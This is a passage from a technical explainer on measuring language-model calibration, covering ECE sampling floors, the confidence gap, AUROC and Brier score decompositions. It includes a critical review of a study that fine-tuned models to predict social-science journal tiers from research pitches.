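An evaluator can find the floor for a particular test by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. Each simulation marks each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence, so an answer with confidence 0.9 is right in about 90% of simulations. The evaluator then computes the ECE of each simulation with the same bins as before. Perhaps 1,000 simulations are enough to show what ECE values to expect from perfect calibration and how often they are at least as high as the observed one. This method does not assume equal bins or equal accuracies.

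The first example has twenty answers, ten at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.6. A perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would have an average ECE of 0.095, and its ECE would be 0.10 or more about 61% of the time. The observed ECE of 0.10 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. With ten times as many answers in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.03, and the ECE would reach 0.10 in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

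*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, presents this procedure as a formal test. Because the confidences stay fixed, each answer stays in the same bin in every simulation. In the survey's example, a classifier had a calibration error of 0.179, computed for each class. Only about 1.6% of 1,000 simulations gave a higher value, so the survey rejects the hypothesis that the classifier was calibrated.

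A variant called consistency resampling also draws a new set of confidences each time, because another test would contain different questions. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes the method and credits it to Bröcker and Smith. However, *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) reports that in earlier experiments with ten classes, the method gave p-values that were too low, so it rejected calibrated models too often.

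A result within the simulated range doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because the test may be too small to detect the error. Roelofs and colleagues estimated how large an error must be for a test to detect it reliably. With fewer than 500 answers, a test could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. They used squared distances and simulated confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, so these numbers are only a rough guide for ECE in a language model. But they suggest that a test with 200 answers can detect little besides serious overconfidence.

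### Less biased estimates

Researchers can also try to correct the ECE estimate instead of comparing it with a floor. Kumar and colleagues simulate new accuracies for each bin around the observed accuracies, rather than around the model's confidences. They estimate the bias as the average amount by which the simulated ECE exceeds the observed ECE, then subtract it from the observed ECE. They tested this on an image classifier, treating the ECE on 47,000 images as the true value. The correction brought estimates from smaller samples much closer to that value, especially with many bins or few images. They called the correction a heuristic and had no proof that it works in general.

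Roelofs and colleagues instead choose the number of bins from the data. Their method, ECE-sweep, starts with a few equal-sized bins and adds more until a bin has lower accuracy than the one below it in confidence. It then uses the last number of bins before this happened. They reason that a sensible model's accuracy shouldn't fall as its confidence rises, so a fall is probably due to chance.

In simulations based on real image classifiers, ECE-sweep had less bias than the usual ECE, and bins with equal numbers of predictions were consistently better than bins of equal width. The researchers also used each measure to choose between temperature scaling and two other recalibration methods for ten classifiers. According to curves they had fitted to the data, ECE-sweep picked the best method for seven classifiers and the usual ECE for three. For perfectly calibrated models, an older corrected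 measure from weather forecasting had less bias than ECE-sweep.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements. ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, but this can be false for language models. In Lee's test, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more confident in its wrong matches than in its correct ones. In such cases the sweep may stop at a single bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, and the result is only the overall difference between confidence and accuracy.

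*V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a separate function to predict how often answers are right at each confidence level. When calibration error is measured by absolute distance, this function only has to identify whether the model's confidence is too high or too low. Where it gets the direction wrong, the resulting error is proportional to the miscalibration at that point, so mistakes about nearly calibrated answers add little error.

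The choice of estimator can change the size of a result without changing the conclusion. *CHAIN* (2026) used four estimators to score forecasts from three language models on eight sets of questions. The average error of the models' direct forecasts ranged from 15.6 to 20.6 depending on the estimator, partly because two of the estimators square the distances, which gives large errors more weight. The paper's proposed forecasting method had a lower error than direct forecasts on all four estimators.

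Better binning can't remove errors in the confidences themselves. If an evaluator measures confidence by sampling a model's answers, the share of the most common answer tends to be too high when two answers are nearly equally likely. For example, if two answers each have a true probability of 0.5, one will usually be ahead by chance in ten samples, and the share of the most common answer will be 0.62 on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) analyzes this bias and an alternative that picks the answer from one group of samples and measures its share in another. This tends to make the confidence too low, because the answer picked from the first group isn't always the most likely one. Both biases shrink as the number of samples grows.

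### Calibration on different questions

Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. On questions where it is right 80% of the time, its true calibration error is zero. On harder questions where the same model is right 50% of the time, the error is 0.30. In the formal definition, the probability that an answer with confidence *p* is right is an average over some distribution of questions, so a different distribution can give a different probability.

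A mixed set of questions can also hide errors that cancel out. If answers with confidence 0.8 are right 90% of the time in economics and 70% in psychology, a test with equal numbers from each field will show perfect calibration. Someone who uses the model only for psychology will find it overconfident by 0.10. Similarly, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* computes calibration separately for each group of medical images before averaging, because cancer was more common in some groups than in others.

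Xie and colleagues measured the ECE of five language models on seven sets of questions. For the first four sets in the table, confidence is the rescaled probability of the chosen label. For the other three, it is a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the options.

| Question set | Task | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending | 0.016 | 0.182 |
| CommonsenseQA | Choose from five answers | 0.025 | 0.196 |
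| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 0.037 | 0.149 |
| AG News | Classify news articles | 0.086 | 0.132 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.137 | 0.069 |
| TriviaQA with documents | Trivia, with retrieved texts | 0.164 | 0.158 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory | 0.315 | 0.255 |

GLM4's ECE was almost twenty times as high on TriviaQA as on HellaSwag. Different ways of measuring confidence may explain some of this gap, but its ECE also varied widely between tasks that used the same measure, and was more than five times as high on AG News as on HellaSwag. Supplying documents roughly halved its ECE on TriviaQA. GLM4 was far better calibrated than Qwen3 on the first three tasks but worse on mathematics and trivia.

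ECE still varied between tasks after fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on examples from all seven tasks, which reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, but its ECE was 0.013 on BoolQ and 0.066 on trivia with documents. The training covered these tasks, so the results don't show how well calibrated the model would be on a new kind of question.

A model that is well calibrated on other tasks may be poorly calibrated in formal reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to fill gaps in proofs made up of equations and to state their confidence. Many of the models were miscalibrated, mostly overconfident, and the researchers warn against relying on a simple confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept.

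Temperature scaling has the same limitation, because the best temperature for one set of questions may be wrong for another. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the test examples, and *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the ordinary method as a single-domain one. The mix of cases may also change over time, even when the model and task stay the same. *TCE* (2023) points out that when the share of positive cases changes, a monitoring team may not be able to tell from the calibration error alone whether the model's calibration has changed or only the mix of cases has. A team can check by marking a sample of recent answers and computing the ECE separately for each kind of case, although each smaller group will have a higher sampling floor.

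## How the two measures can disagree

A model can have a perfect ECE and no confidence gap, or a clear gap and a very poor ECE. Each of the three invented models below gets 70% of its answers right, and the figures leave out sampling error.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Narrow | 0.6 whenever right, 0.4 whenever wrong | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
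| Graded | 0.9 on half its answers, 0.5 on the other half, and right at those rates | 0 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30% of answers that are wrong. The narrow model's confidence identifies every error, but its ECE is 0.40 because all the answers at 0.6 are right and all those at 0.4 are wrong. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme example of a model that could have an AUROC of 1 even if its highest confidence in 10,000 answers were 0.001.

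The graded model gives 100 answers, 50 with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.5, of which 25 are right. Its mean confidence is 0.757 on the 70 right answers and 0.567 on the 30 wrong ones, so the gap is 0.19. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 of the 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the two tie in 850. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100 = 0.74.

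The narrow and graded models have almost the same gap but very different AUROCs. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* points out that the gap is the average difference in confidence over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, whereas AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence. In the narrow model, the right answer's confidence is 0.2 higher in every pair. In the graded model, it is 0.4 higher in about half the pairs, equal in most of the others and lower in 125.

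### The gap of a calibrated model

A calibrated model may have no confidence gap, but calibration determines the size of the gap for a given spread of confidence. Let *c* be the confidence in an answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *a* be the accuracy, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the mean confidence on right and wrong answers.

The covariance of confidence and correctness is the mean of *cy* minus the product of their two means. Because *cy* is zero for every wrong answer, its mean is *am*₁. The mean confidence over all answers is *am*₁ + (1 − *a*)*m*₀. Therefore

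$$\text{Cov}(c,y)=a m_1-a\,[a m_1+(1-a)m_0]=a(1-a)(m_1-m_0)$$

The last bracket is the gap *G*, so *G* is the covariance divided by *a*(1 − *a*). Yates used this relation for human forecasters, and it holds for any model, calibrated or not.

Now suppose the model is calibrated. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9, 90% are right, so the mean of *cy* is 0.9 × 0.9. At every level of confidence, it is *c*². Over all answers, the mean of *cy* is then the mean of *c*², and the accuracy is the same as the mean confidence. The covariance becomes the mean of *c*² minus the square of the mean of *c*, which is the variance of confidence:

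$$G=\frac{\text{Var}(c)}{a(1-a)}$$

The graded model's confidence is always 0.2 from its mean of 0.7, so its variance is 0.04 and its gap is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. The constant model's confidence doesn't vary, so it has no gap. The formula would give 0.04 for the narrow model instead of the true 0.20, because that model isn't calibrated.

The denominator, *a*(1 − *a*), is the variance of correctness, which is 0.21 in the graded model. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.25 among those with confidence 0.5. These average 0.17, so knowing the confidence reduces the variance by 0.04. For a calibrated model, the gap is therefore the share of the variance in correctness that its confidence accounts for, here 19%.

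Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, derives the same formula for medical models that predict who will fall ill. In a hospital example from *Visualizing a marker’s degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, a model that used only age gave a mean risk of death of 0.331 for patients who died and 0.115 for those who survived. If the model was calibrated, age accounted for about 22% of the variation in who died.

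Stern prefers the gap to AUROC partly because the gap's formula is the same however the predictions are distributed, while AUROC also depends on the shape of the distribution. Stern approximates AUROC as 0.5 + 0.28 × SD/(*a*(1 − *a*)), where SD is the standard deviation of the predictions. This approximation fits several smooth distributions. It would give 0.77 for the graded model, slightly above the true 0.74.

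### Models with different accuracy

Because *a*(1 − *a*) is in the denominator, the same variance in confidence can produce different gaps at different accuracies. Suppose a calibrated model has confidence 0.4 on half its answers and 0.6 on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.5 and the variance of its confidence is 0.01, so its gap is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. A calibrated model with confidences of 0.8 and 1.0 in the same proportions has the same variance, but its accuracy is 0.9, so its gap is 0.01/0.09 = 0.11. The AUROC also differs, at 0.60 for the first model and 0.78 for the second.

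*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows how hard such a difference can be to interpret. Seven language models answered the same multiple-choice questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages. Using the probability of the chosen option as confidence, Grimbly found an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was half as high. The lower AUROC could mean that the models were worse at recognizing their errors in the African languages, or just that the questions were harder for them in those languages.

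Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. The difference in AUROC almost disappeared, because the models' confidence predicted correctness poorly on hard English questions too. On the hardest tenth of them, the English AUROC was 0.54. Grimbly also grouped the questions by difficulty in English and compared the languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the difference in AUROC remained, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages in almost every group, so Grimbly could not separate the two explanations.

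A smaller share of right answers does not by itself lower AUROC. When Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until accuracy matched, the difference in AUROC stayed the same. AUROC and the gap depend only on how confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. Random removal changes neither distribution on average, but it does change calibration. Suppose the graded model gives 200 answers, 140 of them right, and an evaluator discards half the right ones at random. The gap stays at 0.19 and the AUROC at 0.74. But answers with confidence 0.9 are now right 82% of the time and those with confidence 0.5 only 33%, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.13.

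Rahnev tested a way to correct people's confidence gaps for task difficulty. He divided each person's gap by the gap that signal detection theory, a standard model of two-choice decisions, predicts from their performance on the task. Uncorrected gaps were much larger on easier versions of a task, but the corrected gaps were 0.23 standard deviations smaller on those versions, a slight overcorrection. As tested, the method applies to choices between two options, so an evaluator could not use it unchanged for the four-class model.

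### The effect of rescaling

Developers often correct a model's confidence by applying the same function to every value. If the function is strictly increasing, the answers keep their order and the AUROC cannot change, but the ECE and the gap can change a great deal. Mapping 0.4 to 0 and 0.6 to 1 would reduce the narrow model's ECE from 0.40 to 0 and increase its gap from 0.20 to 1. No function can create a gap for the constant model, because answers that start with the same confidence must also end with the same confidence.

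Fine-tuning can change the gap in the same way. Suppose an overconfident version of the graded model has confidence 0.95 where the original has 0.9, and 0.85 where the original has 0.5. This version has an ECE of 0.20 and a gap of 0.05. If further training restored the original values, the gap would quadruple, but the model would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC still at 0.74.

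Grimbly tested such a correction with Platt scaling, which fits an increasing S-shaped curve to a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. In the African languages, it reduced the average ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. Grimbly also calculated what share of questions each model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was about 7.5% before and after the correction. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it would have been 51%. For the models' stated confidence, the correction reduced the ECE to 0.04, but the AUROC stayed near 0.5.

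*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem that rescaling doesn't fix. A model has confidence 0.8 in every answer and is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, although anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every error. If the model's original confidence was 0.9, correcting it to 0.8 reduces the average squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. To reduce it further, the developer needs information that the confidence doesn't contain, such as whether the question involves converting units.

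Some corrections make discrimination worse. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy, which creates ties. With two equal-width bins, it would give seven of the ten labels in the section on the confidence gap a confidence of 0.71 and the other three 0.33. The ECE on those labels would be zero, but the AUROC would fall from 0.77 to 0.67. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that histogram binning also lowered AUROC in its experiments, and that better calibration did not lead to better decisions about which predictions to reject.

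Temperature scaling is a special case because it changes the scores behind all the labels, not just the final confidence. With two labels, this amounts to an increasing function of confidence. With three or more, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels, so some answers can change places. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes:

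| Image | Class probabilities | Confidence at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.3 | At *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.299 |

At a temperature of 0.3, image B moves above image A. A's second most probable class, at 0.40, is close to its top class and keeps much of the probability, while B's top class is twice as probable as any other. At a temperature of 3, B falls just below C.

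The effect on AUROC is usually small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the improvements from this reordering as modest and inherently limited. Extreme temperatures can lower AUROC more. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 reduced the average AUROC of a set of classifiers from 0.841 to 0.789.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination:

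$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a model gets the lowest average score by giving the true probabilities. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out alongside several alternatives. If a share *w*ₖ of the answers has confidence *c*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ, then

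$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence, so higher is better. Despite its name, reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better. It is like ECE but uses squared distances.

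| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Narrow | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Graded | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Graded, overconfident version | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The narrow and graded models have similar Brier scores, but the narrow model has the highest possible resolution and poor calibration, while the graded model has perfect calibration and low resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that rescaling can improve only the reliability term. A developer could therefore use it to reduce the narrow model's score to zero, but not to improve the graded model's score.

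Uncertainty is also the Brier score of a model that always gives its own accuracy as its confidence. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses it as a benchmark, so a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The overconfident version of the graded model fails this test because its stated confidence has a worse Brier score than a constant 0.7, even though its AUROC is 0.74.

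For a calibrated model, reliability is zero and resolution equals the variance of confidence, so the Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *G*). So among calibrated models with the same accuracy, the one with the larger gap has the better Brier score. Medical researchers use this link to judge whether a new test improves a risk model. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes the difference between two models' gaps as the difference between their Brier scores, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people with the disease.

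In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) applied Murphy's split to small Qwen2.5 models answering factual and mathematical questions. They compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 items, on which accuracy was 28%. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of five phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers.

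| Source of confidence | ECE, ten bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on activations | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated confidence had the best ECE of the three and agreement among samples the worst, but the Brier score reversed that order. The stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration. The sampling floor for a test of this size is about 0.03 to 0.04, depending on how many bins the answers occupy, so the twofold difference in resolution is much more informative than the difference between 0.033 and 0.034, which is meaningless.

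### Which figures to report

The Brier score can't replace the other measures. A model with 95% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.95 would score 0.05, far better than the graded model's 0.17, even though its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect answers. Resolution also has a weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with correct or incorrect answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier whose probabilities are always exactly reversed, which has the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0.

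A careful report should therefore give accuracy, AUROC, ECE with its sampling floor, and the Brier score. Readers need accuracy to calculate the Brier score's benchmark, *a*(1 − *a*), and to see when models differ in ability, which calls for caution in comparing them. Rescaling confidence can improve the gap but not AUROC, and the sampling floor indicates how much of the ECE could be due to chance. The gap is easy to explain and can be a useful addition to these figures, but it shouldn't be reported without them.

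Finlay and colleagues report all of these except the floor. The table shows three versions of their 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They trained one version only to answer correctly. CoCA-lite also learned to state its confidence before reasoning, and CALIBER learned to state it before and after. The CALIBER figures use the confidence stated after the answer. The floor, in the last column, is calculated from the accuracy.

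| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.833 | 0.528 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.139 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.828 | 0.508 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| CALIBER | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |

CoCA-lite and CALIBER have almost the same accuracy and ECE. The test had 1,000 questions with three answers each. If the answers fill ten bins, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE between about 0.02 and 0.03, so CALIBER's ECE is compatible with perfect calibration. But CoCA-lite's AUROC is close to 0.5, and its Brier score is almost exactly that of a constant, so its stated confidence was about as useful as giving 83% for every answer.

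## A study that read calibrated confidence as expertise

Gong and colleagues measured the confidence gap and ECE in 24 fine-tuned models, three for each of eight social sciences. All 24 were more confident, on average, when they were right than when they were wrong, and the researchers present this as a sign of real judgment. An earlier version of the study, *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, March 2026), covered only management, which turned out to have the smallest confidence gap of the eight fields.

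### Predicting a journal's tier from a pitch

Each test item is a pitch of 120 to 150 words that a language model wrote from a published article. The pitch describes the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution, but leaves out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch describes an experiment on whether listing video gaming on a résumé affects how employers see a job applicant. The fine-tuned model reads each pitch and answers "exceptional", "strong", "fair" or "limited".

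The correct answer is the tier of the journal that published the article. In management, the researchers sorted 19 journals into tiers themselves. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the researchers checked the nominations against citation figures, published rankings and surveys. The top tier in economics is the five leading general journals, while the lowest includes *Agricultural Economics* and *Post-Soviet Affairs*. A pitch doesn't name its journal, but its topic may hint at the tier. In psychology, the type of article may too, because two of the four top journals mainly publish reviews. Gong and colleagues flagged such journals for sensitivity checks.

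They fine-tuned Alibaba's open models Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano separately for each field. The test sets contain 120 pitches in management and 200 in every other field, with equal numbers from each tier. Guessing randomly or giving every pitch the same label would therefore get 25% right.

| Field | Training examples | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1-nano | Best untuned or frontier model |
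|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 76.0% | 81.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.5% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 53.5% | 53.5% | 55.5% | 33.5% |
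| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 51.0% | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the same three models scored between 22.5% and 31.5%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in all 24 cases, by 25 to 54 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning did little better than the untuned models, averaging 34.3% and 30.9% over the eight fields. In management, the researchers also tested 11 frontier models from March 2026, which averaged 31.1%. Six of them never used the label "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 87% of the pitches the same label.

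### Sorting and ranking

A model that can't sort pitches into four tiers may still be able to rank them. Gong and colleagues showed several models 300 pairs of management pitches and asked which pitch in each pair was better, a task where guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4.1, a larger model that they fine-tuned only for management, chose correctly in 84.3% of the pairs, although its training included no comparisons. On the 150 pairs from neighboring tiers, it was right 78.7% of the time.

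The researchers present this as evidence that fine-tuning taught the model a general ordering of ideas. But GPT-4.1 already scored 76.0% before fine-tuning, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.7% and 77.3%. Fine-tuning added about 8 points here, compared with 25 to 54 points on the four-label test. Much of the untuned and frontier models' shortfall on the four-label test apparently came from not knowing where journals draw the lines between tiers.

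Other tests of what such models can judge also had mixed results. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a language model's overall score for a finance paper predicted publication in a top-three journal. The useful information was in the model's judgments of correctness and exposition, which a short pitch mostly leaves out. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports a November test that compared recent models with a leading scholar in political economy. Many of the models designed studies at least as well as the scholar, but only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was significantly better at choosing research questions.

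### The confidence gap and ECE in eight fields

Gong and colleagues use the largest of the four label probabilities as the model's confidence. They compute ECE with ten bins, each 0.075 wide, from 0.25 (the lowest possible confidence) to 1. The gaps below are averages over the three models, and the p-value is the largest of their three Mann-Whitney p-values. The means in the last row can be calculated from the other rows.

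| Field | Confidence gap | Largest p-value | ECE, GPT-4.1-nano | ECE, Qwen3-4B | ECE, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.237 | < 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Sociology | 0.176 | < 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.180 | 0.086 |
| Economics | 0.164 | < 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.178 |
| Public administration | 0.130 | < 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.141 |
| Business and finance | 0.116 | < 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.219 |
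| Communication | 0.115 | < 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.099 |
| Political science | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.078 | 0.127 | 0.147 |
| Management | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 0.358 | 0.146 |
| Mean | 0.136 | | 0.092 | 0.139 | 0.133 |

The supplement's text differs slightly from this table. In one place it gives the range of the gap as 0.066 to 0.231. It also lists communication as the field with the lowest average ECE, at 0.097, although the table lists psychology at 0.052.

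The gap is positive for every model in every field, and even the weakest result is unlikely to be due to chance. In management, a p-value of 0.014 over 120 pitches corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63.

The evidence on calibration is less uniform. The paper's main text gives a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.092, but this figure covers only GPT-4.1-nano, which the researchers chose for the headline result because it had the lowest average on the same tests. The mean over all 24 cases is 0.121.

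These tests are also small enough for the sampling floor to matter. A perfectly calibrated model with GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy in each field, and with its answers spread evenly over the ten bins, would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 in psychology, 0.11 in management and 0.089 on average. Real answers fill the bins unevenly, so the true floor is somewhat lower, but most of GPT-4.1-nano's ECE could still be sampling noise. Its ECE of 0.142 in communication is probably too high for noise to explain, as are several of the two Qwen models' values. Gong and colleagues have released the individual predictions, so other researchers could find the exact floor by simulation.

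Qwen3-4B's calibration error of 0.358 in management is far too large to be sampling error. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.95, while its accuracy was 59.2%. It can't have been underconfident throughout, because its mean confidence would then have been 0.23, below the minimum of 0.25. Yet it was the most accurate of the three models in management, and its confidence still distinguished right labels from wrong ones.

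A gap can come from differences between labels, just as it can from differences between easy and hard topics. In economics, Qwen3-30B's "fair" labels were right 97% of the time and its "limited" labels 91%, but its "exceptional" labels were right only 64% of the time and its "strong" labels 48%. If we replaced the model's confidence in each label with the accuracy of that kind of label, so that every "fair" got 0.97 and every "strong" 0.48, the gap on these pitches would be 0.21, more than the three models' average of 0.164. In psychology, where all four labels were right between 80% and 90% of the time, the same rule would give a gap of only 0.01. Differences between labels could therefore account for most of the economics gap, but the much larger gap in psychology must have another source.

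### Comparison with GPT-5.5 and human reviewers

For comparison, Gong and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off to read its label probabilities. Its accuracy averaged 32.4%. Its ECE averaged 0.626 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.660 across fields. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.95, though only about a third of its labels were right. GPT-5.2 had an even higher ECE of 0.701.

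The fine-tuned models were much better calibrated than GPT-5.5. But the calibration tables don't cover the three models before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much fine-tuning changed any model's confidence. The frontier reasoning models are missing too, because the researchers collected only those models' labels, not their probabilities.

The comparison with people covers only management. The researchers recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty. Each person labeled some of the pitches and rated their confidence in each label from 1, "not at all confident", to 5, "extremely confident". Dividing the human gaps by 4, the width of that scale, makes them roughly comparable with the models' gap:

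| Group | Ratings | Accuracy | Gap, original scale | Gap, 0 to 1 | Rank correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 384 | 36.2% | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| Junior researchers | 2,530 | 31.7% | 0.176 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| Three fine-tuned models | 120 each | 58.3% | 0.067 | 0.067 | about 0.22 or more |

After rescaling, the models' average gap is about 2.3 times the experts' and 1.5 times the junior researchers'. Without it, the people would seem to have larger gaps than the models. The difference in rank correlation, which doesn't depend on the units, is larger. The models' rank correlation is derived from the p-value of the weakest one.

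The experts' gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and the junior researchers' was, but this difference mainly reflects the number of ratings. Both correlations are weak, and the junior researchers' correlation of 0.10 would also have missed the usual threshold with only 384 ratings.

Confidence was also measured differently in people and models. A person who chose 3 out of 5 was describing how confident they felt, not estimating a 50% chance of being right. Nobody asked the models how confident they were, and their figure is the probability they gave the label. The human correlations may have been weaker because some people rate their confidence high on everything and each expert rated only about eight pitches. The task was also harder for people, which tends to shrink the confidence gap. Even a majority vote of the experts was right on only 41.6% of the 89 pitches where it produced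 a winner, and the experts agreed with each other on the exact label barely more often than chance.

### Accepting only the most confident labels

In selective prediction, a user accepts the labels with the highest confidence and passes the other pitches to someone else. Coverage is the share of labels the user accepts. Gong and colleagues sorted each model's labels by confidence and measured accuracy at several levels of coverage. These are averages over the three models:

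| Field | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100.0% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 81.3% |
| Economics | 98.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% | 66.8% |
| Sociology | 98.3% | 92.0% | 74.7% | 56.3% |
| Communication | 98.3% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% |
| Management | 97.2% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| Public administration | 93.3% | 77.3% | 65.0% | 52.7% |
| Business and finance | 90.0% | 81.3% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
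| Political science | 81.7% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 54.3% |
| Mean | 94.6% | 84.7% | 74.3% | 60.8% |

The 94.6% in the first column, one of the study's main results, comes from very few pitches per model, with 20 in most fields and 12 in management. At the 95% confidence level, a model that gets all 20 right could still have a true accuracy as low as 83%, and one that gets all 12 right could be as low as 74%. Over all 24 cases, 25 of the 456 labels in the most confident tenth were wrong. These labels are not independent, because the three models in each field labeled the same pitches.

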